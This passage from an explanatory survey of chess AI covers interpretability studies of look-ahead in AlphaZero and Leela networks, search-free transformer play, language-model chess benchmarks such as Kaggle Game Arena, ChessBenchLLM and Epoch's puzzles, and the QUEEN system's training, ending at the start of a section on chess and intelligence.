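The gaps between the two engines are small enough to be due to chance. CCRL's testers had only just begun testing Stockfish 19 when these lists came out.

The same engine is rated about 260 points higher in one variant than in the other because each list is a separate pool. Pohl (2026), who runs another list, fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to distinguish it from human ratings.

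### What grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero

A network that learns without human games might still develop something resembling human understanding of chess. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many familiar chess concepts had emerged in the network during training, although nobody had programmed them in. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was one of the researchers.

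Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the 2023 preprint, looked for concepts that people don't have. When the network processes a position, its artificial neurons produce a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, they took a position, compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a worse line, and solved

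minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Here v is the direction the researchers were looking for (not the value estimate), z⁺ holds the activations along the line AlphaZero preferred, and z⁻ holds those along the worse line. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, makes most of those entries zero. The resulting direction uses few neurons and is more strongly present along the preferred line than along the worse one. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

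This produces many useless directions, so the researchers applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another program. They took an early, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human grandmasters' games, and it removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

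Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
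|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

The paper prints a gain of 6% for the fourth player, which doesn't match its counts. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

All four players improved, but the study had no control group that studied other positions in between. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. They concede that the players may have just learned to expect strange moves, or that the second set of puzzles may have been easier. They also did not test whether the players won more games afterward.

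One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoked Black into pushing the h-pawn one square, and then retreated to e3. The purpose of the detour appears five moves after it began, when White can let Black take the queen in return for a knight and a bishop and simply continue developing pieces. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king exposed, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

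## Look-ahead inside a neural network that does not search

AlphaZero and Leela use search to check what their networks suggest, but each network can also choose a move without search. It may only recognize moves that tend to work in similar positions, or it may work out, somewhere in its layers, what would follow a move. The second would count as look-ahead too, since look-ahead means choosing a move by considering the positions that could follow it, whatever the method.

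### Strong play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network could learn to imitate Stockfish's search. They took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They converted the scores into winning chances, so that a lead of one pawn counts as 59%. Their largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million adjustable weights. It learned to predict the winning chance for a given position and move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

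The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess against people but 2299 against other programs. Its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached 2713 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network's rating may be lower against programs because they play on in lost positions where people resign, because the two pools of players rarely mix, and because programs punish tactical slips more reliably than people do. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required finding every move of the solution. AlphaZero's policy output, used without search, solved 56.1%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in the training games, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers.

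Some of the network's failures come from the training data. The input contains only the current position, so the network can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time. Ruoss and colleagues also labelled every forced mate as a 100% winning chance, so a mate in three got the same label as a mate in five. With several winning plans rated equally, the network sometimes switched between them and failed to finish a won game. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all five scored above 99%, so the program did get a little help from search, but only in positions that were already won.

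*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved on this result with a smaller network of 191 million weights, trained on games that Leela had played against itself with search. It also changed how the network represents the board. Ruoss and colleagues' network treats the squares as one long line with two opposite corners at its ends, although a bishop can cross between those corners in one move. The new network learns which squares are related and adjusts those relationships to the position. The table uses Monroe and colleagues' measurements, which give the older network a slightly lower puzzle score than Ruoss and colleagues reported.

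| Network | How it chooses | Rating | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Chessformer | Scores the position after each legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Chessformer | Picks the most probable move in one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |

In Ruoss and colleagues' own tournament, Stockfish had an Elo rating of 2711 when given 50 milliseconds per legal move. If the two tournaments are comparable, the best of these networks would score about 20% against it.

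A network can get good results from accurate judgement alone, so good results don't show that it looks ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives the example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break down. One of Leela's networks found the only drawing move and rated the position as a draw. A program that relies on search might need a very long search to confirm this.

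Ruoss and colleagues found one hint that their networks calculate step by step, which should require many layers. Among networks of equal size, those with 8 and 16 layers solved 79.5% and 81.3% of puzzles, while those with 2 and 4 layers solved 54.7% and 40.5%. But the network with 32 layers did no better than the one with 8, and recognizing complicated patterns may also take several layers.

### Looking inside Leela's network

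*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the calculation inside one of Leela's networks. The study uses only the policy output of this network, which has a Lichess rating above 2600 without search.

The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates these lists. Each layer also has 24 components called attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. The score for a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The researchers guessed that the network might also store information about later moves on the squares involved in them.

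"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela on positions that it was unlikely to solve by recognition alone. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. They dropped the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve. They also dropped those that the full network got wrong, because it might have been following a different line. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5%. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

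In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added or removed. Then they reran the original puzzle but replaced the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the altered version. If the probability of the right move fell, the original activations contained something the network needed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network, to disturb whatever allows Leela to solve the harder puzzles.

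The altered square mattered most in the early layers, since the two versions differed only there. The landing square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third ply, h4 in the example, became unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive one in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

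One attention head, number 12 in layer 12, often carries information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. A head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that control how much information passes between them. Setting the weight for those two landing squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. This did more damage than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so the network must have other ways of using the information.

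Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. For puzzles with lines longer than three plies, the researchers stopped the heads that matched the piece moving on the third ply from carrying information out of that piece's landing square. If a rook was going to land on h4, for example, the rook heads could no longer pass on what a rook there would attack. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This experiment gives the most direct evidence of them all that the network works out consequences, because the piece is not yet on that square when the network chooses its move.

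Finally, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that tries to read a fact from the activations. Given the landing square t of the first move, it scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third ply:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t).

Here h_y and h_t are the activations of the two squares, and training adjusts the matrices U and V. The probe was right in 92% of puzzles, but in only 15% when the researchers trained it on a network with random weights. The trained network must therefore contain the information in an easily readable form. Patching provides evidence that the network also uses this information, which a probe alone can't show.

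The network's activations gave much weaker evidence that it represented the opponent's reply. Even when the reply landed on a square of its own, replacing that square's activations had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles.

### Longer lines and rival lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines and reported that the same network processes information "up to seven moves ahead". He counts each side's turn as a move, so the first move is the one the network is about to choose and the seventh is that player's fourth.

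Cruz sorted the puzzles by where the pieces land. In a puzzle labelled 112, the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, and the player's next move lands on a different square. In a puzzle labelled 123, all three moves land on different squares. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most in the 112 puzzles, and no single head had a strong effect in the 123 puzzles.

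Longer lines also gave mixed results. Patching the fifth ply's landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where both of the opponent's moves are captures on the square the player has just moved to. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth ply lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz had only 2,200 puzzles for the seventh ply. His probe predicted that ply's landing square with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network, and he puts the limit of the network's look-ahead at about seven plies.

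For another test, Cruz found 609 positions with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about 50%. Each move began a different three-ply line. Patching the landing square of the third ply in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. A program that compares two continuations would behave this way. The effects were smaller than in the puzzles with a single solution, and the test covered only two lines per position, so it is far from showing that the network searches a tree.

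Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a similar result using a different method and a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with thousands of simpler components, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as an enemy knight. For each of the network's top two moves, they then listed the 100 components with the most influence. On average, only 7% of all the components listed appeared on both lists. So the network evaluates rival moves largely separately, although this doesn't show how far ahead it follows each one.

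Lin and colleagues also measured how often the network solves mating puzzles without search.

| Mate in | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

The decline could mean that look-ahead inside the network becomes less reliable with distance, as Cruz's probes suggest. But long mates are also rarer, so the network has had fewer examples to learn from.

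### Solutions that the last layers discard

A network can calculate the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens, which leaves out what the later layers would add and sends the intermediate activations straight to the output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. They also had these shortened networks play one another.

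| Layers in use | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 351 |
| First 6 | 993 |
| First 12 | 1117 |
| First 14 | 1670 |
| All 15 | 2268 |

The last layer adds about 600 points, but it also loses some solutions. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which an earlier layer preferred the right move but the complete network did not. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and 87.3% involve a sacrifice. In 68.3%, the network chose a quiet move instead.

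An earlier layer could have found the right move by chance, especially if it favours checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third ply was again unusually important, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They also selected cases in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first before the last layer. In 29.9% of these, cutting the single connection in layer 12 removed the right move from first place. Look-ahead therefore contributes to at least some of the forgotten solutions. In the rest, the network may use other connections, or a preference for forcing moves may be enough to find the right move.

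Sandmann and colleagues used terms from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation, such as king safety, to find out why the last layers change the network's choice of move. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each term on average, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 10, the average change is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = +8 points. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers gave more weight to protecting the network's own side.

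The researchers then shifted the activations in the second-to-last layer in a direction that reduces the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 solutions and losing 129. Shifts in random directions helped much less. A preference for safe moves is therefore a likely cause of many of these failures.

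However, with the same shift, the network solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so making the network favor riskier moves helps even when there is no earlier solution to restore. The 71.7% therefore doesn't measure how often the network had found the answer by looking ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether training had taught the network to reject these moves. Leela's network, like AlphaZero's, learns to predict how its search divides its visits among the possible moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the solution. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it usually helps, and carries over to positions where it does harm.

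Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. They traced the effect to components that respond to defensive needs, such as whether the queen has protection.

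### What stored patterns could still explain

The experiments show that in difficult puzzles with a forced solution, information about a later move often helps Leela's network choose the first one. The evidence is strongest for the player's next move, two plies after the first, and for lines that begin with a sacrifice. The experiments provide little evidence about quiet positions, where no single line stands out. Researchers haven't run these tests on Ruoss and colleagues' network, but Jenner and colleagues think it is similar enough that it may also look ahead.

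General patterns might explain the results, though memorized positions can't. Suppose the network has learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when a pawn must capture the knight and a rook can then reach h4. Because this pattern includes h4, disturbing the activations there would prevent the network from recognizing it, and a probe could learn to read h4 from it. The network would then choose moves much as masters do according to Chase and Simon's recognition theory.

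The experiments with the knight, bishop and rook heads are evidence against a simple list of such patterns, because these heads seem to combine a future square with the way a piece moves. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 responds to similar sequences whether they begin on the first ply or the third, so one mechanism covers many situations. But the head's effect depends on where the captures take place and whether the line ends in mate, and a large collection of specialized patterns could also produce this dependence.

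Better evidence about how the network handles the opponent's replies would help to distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A player who looks ahead has to find the opponent's best reply before judging a move, but these studies found little direct effect from the squares where distinct replies land. The puzzles mostly leave the opponent little choice, so they are a poor test of whether the network compares replies. Cruz concludes that he can't tell the two explanations apart, and suggests testing networks on positions unlike those in their training data, or on chess with slightly different rules.

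## How well language models play chess

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which play only chess, a language model is a general AI system trained mainly on text. It learns chess from the games and commentary in that text. Engines are still far stronger. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced a chess competition for language models in August 2025, said that Stockfish or AlphaZero would beat them all. Researchers therefore compare language models with one another, with weak engines and with people.

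Chess came back as a test because other tests had become less useful. Leading models were approaching 100% on some fixed sets of questions, so those sets no longer separated the best models from the rest. The models might also have seen the answers during training. Asking people which of two replies they prefer avoids both problems, but the result then depends on their taste. A chess game has a definite result, soon reaches positions that nobody has written about, and gets harder as the opponent improves. Chess puzzles also require few requests to a model. *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a set of 100 positions from the research institute Epoch AI, usually takes one request per puzzle. These advantages don't establish how much a chess score reveals about a model's other abilities.

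### Prompts, retries and forfeits

Most tests describe the position in a notation called FEN, which lists the board row by row and writes each run of empty squares as a number. The top row of the AlphaZero position shown earlier becomes "r2r1qk1". To work out that the queen is on f8, a reader has to count past a rook, two empty squares, another rook and one more empty square. Some tests add a drawing of the board or a record of the game so far.

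*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of Google's competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests. ChessBenchLLM, a small independent project, rates language models on a public ladder. These two tests and Epoch AI's puzzles treat a model quite differently.

| Test | What the model receives | What happens after an illegal move |
|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | FEN and the game record | Three retries, then a loss |
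| ChessBenchLLM | FEN, a drawn board, the game record, the opponent's last move and the model's own earlier reasoning | One retry; a second illegal move loses |
| Epoch AI's puzzles | FEN only | The answer counts as wrong |

None of the three gives the model a list of legal moves. Even a program that picks at random would never break the rules if it had such a list, so the test would no longer show whether a model can work out where the pieces may go. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a chess network that follows instructions about playing style. A separate chess program removes every illegal move before the network's choice counts, so the network's perfect legality is not evidence that it can work out the legal moves itself.

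Small error rates add up over a game. If each of a model's attempted moves has an independent 0.5% chance of being illegal, about 22% of its 50-move games will contain at least one illegal attempt (1 − 0.995^50). On the same assumption of equal, independent risk, the table shows how many 50-move games a model would forfeit under different rules.

| Rule for losing the game | 99.5% legal | 98% legal | 90% legal |
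|---|---|---|---|
| First illegal attempt | 22% | 64% | 99% |
| Second illegal attempt in the game | 3% | 27% | 97% |
| Second illegal attempt at the same move | 0.1% | 2% | 39% |
| Fourth illegal attempt at the same move | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

A model 90% of whose moves are legal would lose almost every game under the first rule and almost none under the last, which Game Arena uses. ChessBenchLLM's rule could be either of the middle two, because its description is unclear about whether the count restarts with each move.

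A model that has lost track of where the pieces are may well repeat its mistake on the retry, so real errors aren't independent, and forfeits are probably more common than the last two rows suggest. Errors also cluster late in the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that in games with many retries, typically only 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half, probably in part because the models had memorized standard openings. One frequent error was a move that left the model's own king in check. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while the two weakest models consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

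An illegal move shows that the model had the board or the rules wrong, even if a retry saves the game. The same confusion can lead to a legal move that gives away a piece, and such errors are not included in counts of illegal moves. A model can also play only legal moves and still be weak. On ChessBenchLLM's ladder, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both set to high reasoning effort, each had 99.7% of their moves accepted at the first attempt, yet their ratings were 1,030 points apart.

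### Kaggle Game Arena

Game Arena opened in August 2025 with a knockout tournament between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won its quarter-final, semi-final and final 4–0 each, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. It beat Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, in the final. Grok 4 had led early in the competition but repeatedly lost its queen on the last day. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third* quotes Musk's reply that xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess".

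A four-game match is weak evidence. The organizers ranked the same models from more than 40 games per pairing. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* gives estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. By Elo's formula, a 291-point gap gives the stronger side an expected score of 84% per game. If no games were drawn, it would win 4–0 about half the time.

In the February 2026 update, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the full results for 11 models, with 40 games between each pair.

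| Model | Game Arena rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 |
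| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed |

The organizers set the weakest model's rating to zero, so these ratings aren't comparable to human ones. But the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and o3, the winner six months earlier, gives Gemini an expected score of 86% against o3.

When the opening was not fixed, the models all played the Sicilian Defence, so a model could have done well by memorizing one opening. The organizers therefore ran a second competition in which games started from 20 popular pairs of first moves. The ranking of the models barely changed. In both competitions, Stockfish's evaluations stayed roughly even through the opening, and the stronger models pulled ahead in the middle of the game.

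Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, says these models play by pattern recognition and "intuition" rather than calculation, and notes that their written reasoning mentions familiar ideas such as king safety. Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind, and the post reports no experiment that separates recognition from calculation. ChessBenchLLM's ratings suggest that recognition is not enough. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much text they write before answering. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium effort. Illegal moves must account for some of that gap, since 99.7% of its moves were legal at high effort and 95.2% at medium, but a model that played mainly by intuition should not depend so heavily on the text it writes first.

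### An independent ladder

ChessBenchLLM rates language models by having them play each other and a few anchors, which are programs with fixed ratings. Two anchors are Maia networks, which imitate human players of a given level, and one is Eubos, a conventional engine. The anchors have played thousands of games on Lichess, so the benchmark's ratings approximate Lichess ratings for slow games. These were some of the ratings on 15 November 2026.

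| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
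| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The project converts 2243 to a FIDE rating of about 2132, but calls such conversions rough. Carbon's interval is more than 400 points wide, and the first two models' ratings are too close to tell which is stronger. At high effort, Carbon had played only one game, which it lost. Ratings at the top of the ladder are also poorly anchored, because Eubos, at 2357, is the only anchor above 1816. No language model had beaten Eubos, which had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. Elo's formula, however, gives a player rated 2243 an expected score of 34% against it.

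The bottom of the rating scale is anchored to a program that moves at random. The project rated this program 400 because Lichess ratings go no lower, so the number doesn't measure the program's strength. GPT-5.5's rating of 378 therefore means that it did about as well as a random mover. Forfeits may account for part of this. A model that makes legal moves 97.2% of the time would lose about 42% of its 50-move games if a second illegal attempt in a game meant a forfeit. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 1866 at medium effort with 97.9% legal moves, so forfeits can't be the whole explanation.

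The ratings don't rise steadily with release date. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was rated 770 points below GPT-5.4, released a month earlier. The best model that answers without reasoning first is gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from September 2023, which outranked many later models that do reason. OpenAI built it to continue text rather than hold a conversation, and a chess game in standard notation is text it can continue. That may be why it plays so much better than the conversational gpt-3.5-turbo, which was rated −500, but the ladder doesn't test this.

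Higher effort settings don't always improve a model's play. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1225 at low effort, 1507 at medium, 1587 at high and 1495 at the highest setting. The last three scores are too close to rank. GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement above low effort.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, July 2026) reported on 13 language models that played more than 800 games in four formats. None of them beat Maia-1100, a network that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to random play. The best models now rate higher than Maia-1100. In November, 14 entries on ChessBenchLLM's ladder had 95% intervals entirely above Maia-1100's rating of 1628. Eleven of them were versions of Gemini at various effort settings.

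GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, just after these ratings, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

### The same models on another test

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) also rates language models on the Lichess scale. Its October 2026 results come from 32 games per model against eight engine opponents rated from 1978 to 2865. Three of its models were also on ChessBenchLLM's ladder at the same effort setting.

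| Model (high effort) | Bhaskar and colleagues | ChessBenchLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 2178 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 1587 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 735 |

The results for Gemini agree closely, but those for Luna differ by more than 1,000 points, which is far too much to be due to chance. Several differences between the tests could contribute. Bhaskar and colleagues started every game after two standard moves by each side, and all their opponents were stronger than most of those on the ladder. Luna also seems unusually sensitive to its settings, since its ladder rating rose from 735 to 1585 when its effort setting went from high to the highest level. A language model's rating therefore depends on the test and the settings as well as on the model.

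Bhaskar and colleagues also tested whether the models could predict how play would continue. Each model gave its move and the line it expected to follow, and the researchers used Stockfish to find mistakes, defined as moves that cut the winning chance by at least ten percentage points. In 1,000 tactical puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first move was free of such mistakes 82.5% of the time, but its whole line was free of them only 66.9% of the time. About a fifth of its acceptable first moves came with a faulty continuation. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures were similar, at 81.9% and 65.1%. As with Leela's network, choosing a good move doesn't prove that a model has correctly worked out what follows.

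### Epoch's puzzles

A puzzle set tests the choice of a single move, with no opponent and no forfeits. Epoch AI generated its positions with a program so that no model would have seen them before. The program played six random moves for each side and then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searched for positions where one move was clearly best and the weaker version had missed it. The program discarded positions where the answer was an obvious capture, such as taking an undefended piece, and found a suitable position about once in five games.

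Five people each tried 20 of the 100 puzzles without help.

| Player | Rating | Solved | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| B | 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 |

Player D's score leaves out one puzzle because D accidentally saw an engine's solution to it. Each player was given only 20 puzzles, so the differences between their scores mean little. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 53% to 89%, and player B did better than player C despite a rating 230 points lower. The sample was also harder than the full set, since AI models averaged 5.4 percentage points lower on it.

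When Epoch AI published the set in December 2025, the best of the leading models solved less than 40% of the puzzles, no better than the weakest of the five people. That result is a poor guide to current models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon came out later and the test has since changed. Generality Labs audited the test in October 2026 and approved the puzzles, but found that several versions of Claude often reached their text limit before submitting a move. These cases were counted as wrong answers, even though the model might have found the move.

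Version 2, released on 14 October 2026, gives each model up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle. If a reply breaks off at the model's length limit, the program prompts the model to continue. If the model uses up its million tokens, the program prompts it to answer immediately. The answer now has to match Stockfish's move exactly. Previously, another language model extracted the answer from each reply. Epoch AI reran every model it could and found broadly similar scores, but it no longer displays the version 1 scores.

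### What chess training and search add

General models learn chess as a by-product, so training them on chess should help. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess and brought its performance close to that of much larger reasoning models. But C1-4B, another small chess-trained model, which learned from a stronger system's explanations, lost all 32 of its games in Bhaskar and colleagues' test.

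Another approach is to add search. *Mastering board games by external and internal planning with language models* (Schultz and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper, distinguishes two ways of doing this. In external planning, a separate program runs the search and uses the model to suggest moves and judge positions. In internal planning, the model itself writes out the branches of the search before choosing a move. Bhaskar and colleagues cite the DeepMind work as an earlier case of training a network on the results of a search, and apply the same idea to explanations in ordinary language.

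QUEEN joins a general language model with three billion weights to one of Leela's chess networks, which has 240 million. Added layers let the language model read the chess network's activations. The researchers first trained these layers on questions about the current board, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which can give check. They then used the same kinds of questions about the position after up to eight more moves. After training, the model placed the pieces correctly in 99.97% of these future positions and correctly answered 96% of the questions about moves and attacks in them.

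After this groundwork and some examples of written analysis, the model reached a rating of 1782 and found an acceptable first move in 73.9% of the tactical puzzles. Without the questions about the board, that share fell to 1.3%. It was 9.7% when the researchers replaced Leela's network with a plain written list of the pieces. Both reduced versions were rated 514, the same as C1-4B.

Next came the search. For each of several hundred thousand positions, QUEEN proposed three moves and analyzed the position after each one. If all three moves were bad, Stockfish's choice replaced the worst. Another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trained on that explanation if its main line was an improvement. After training, QUEEN could produce in a single analysis what had previously taken four, much as AlphaZero's network learned to predict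 the outcome of its own search. The researchers repeated this seven times. QUEEN's rating started at 1782, and after each round it was 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697.

Each rating is based on 32 games, so the margin of error is probably more than 100 points either way. The dip in the fifth round may be chance, but the overall rise is not. The final rating is close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in Lichess blitz and almost 500 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro's. During play, QUEEN writes an analysis instead of running a search program. The analysis covers 30 plies on average, counting all the lines it mentions.

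Much of this strength comes from Leela's network, which is stronger on its own than QUEEN. But the language model doesn't just copy the network's choice, as the two agreed in only 46% of 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves. Stockfish also corrected the training data throughout, so the result doesn't show that a language model can reach this level by practising alone.

QUEEN's explanations improved less than its moves. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade them from 1 to 5 on how accurately they used chess ideas. QUEEN averaged 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for Sol, which graded its own explanations. The researchers think combining explanations passes on false claims about patterns on the board, because the training checks the moves in a line but not the reasons for them.

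## What a chess result says about intelligence

QUEEN plays better chess than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its language model is small and would probably do worse than Gemini at nearly everything else. Early AI researchers expected chess skill and general ability to go together. In a 1958 paper on their chess program, NSS, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

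Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, dates the remark to a later paper and explains that it seemed plausible because people had long treated skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. According to the Computer History Museum, the founders of artificial intelligence also inherited a philosophical tradition that ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social abilities.

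They argued that because strong human players think hard about their moves, a machine that plays as well must be thinking too. This follows only if playing well requires thinking roughly as people do, and in 1958 nobody knew whether it did.

### Forecasts and a bet

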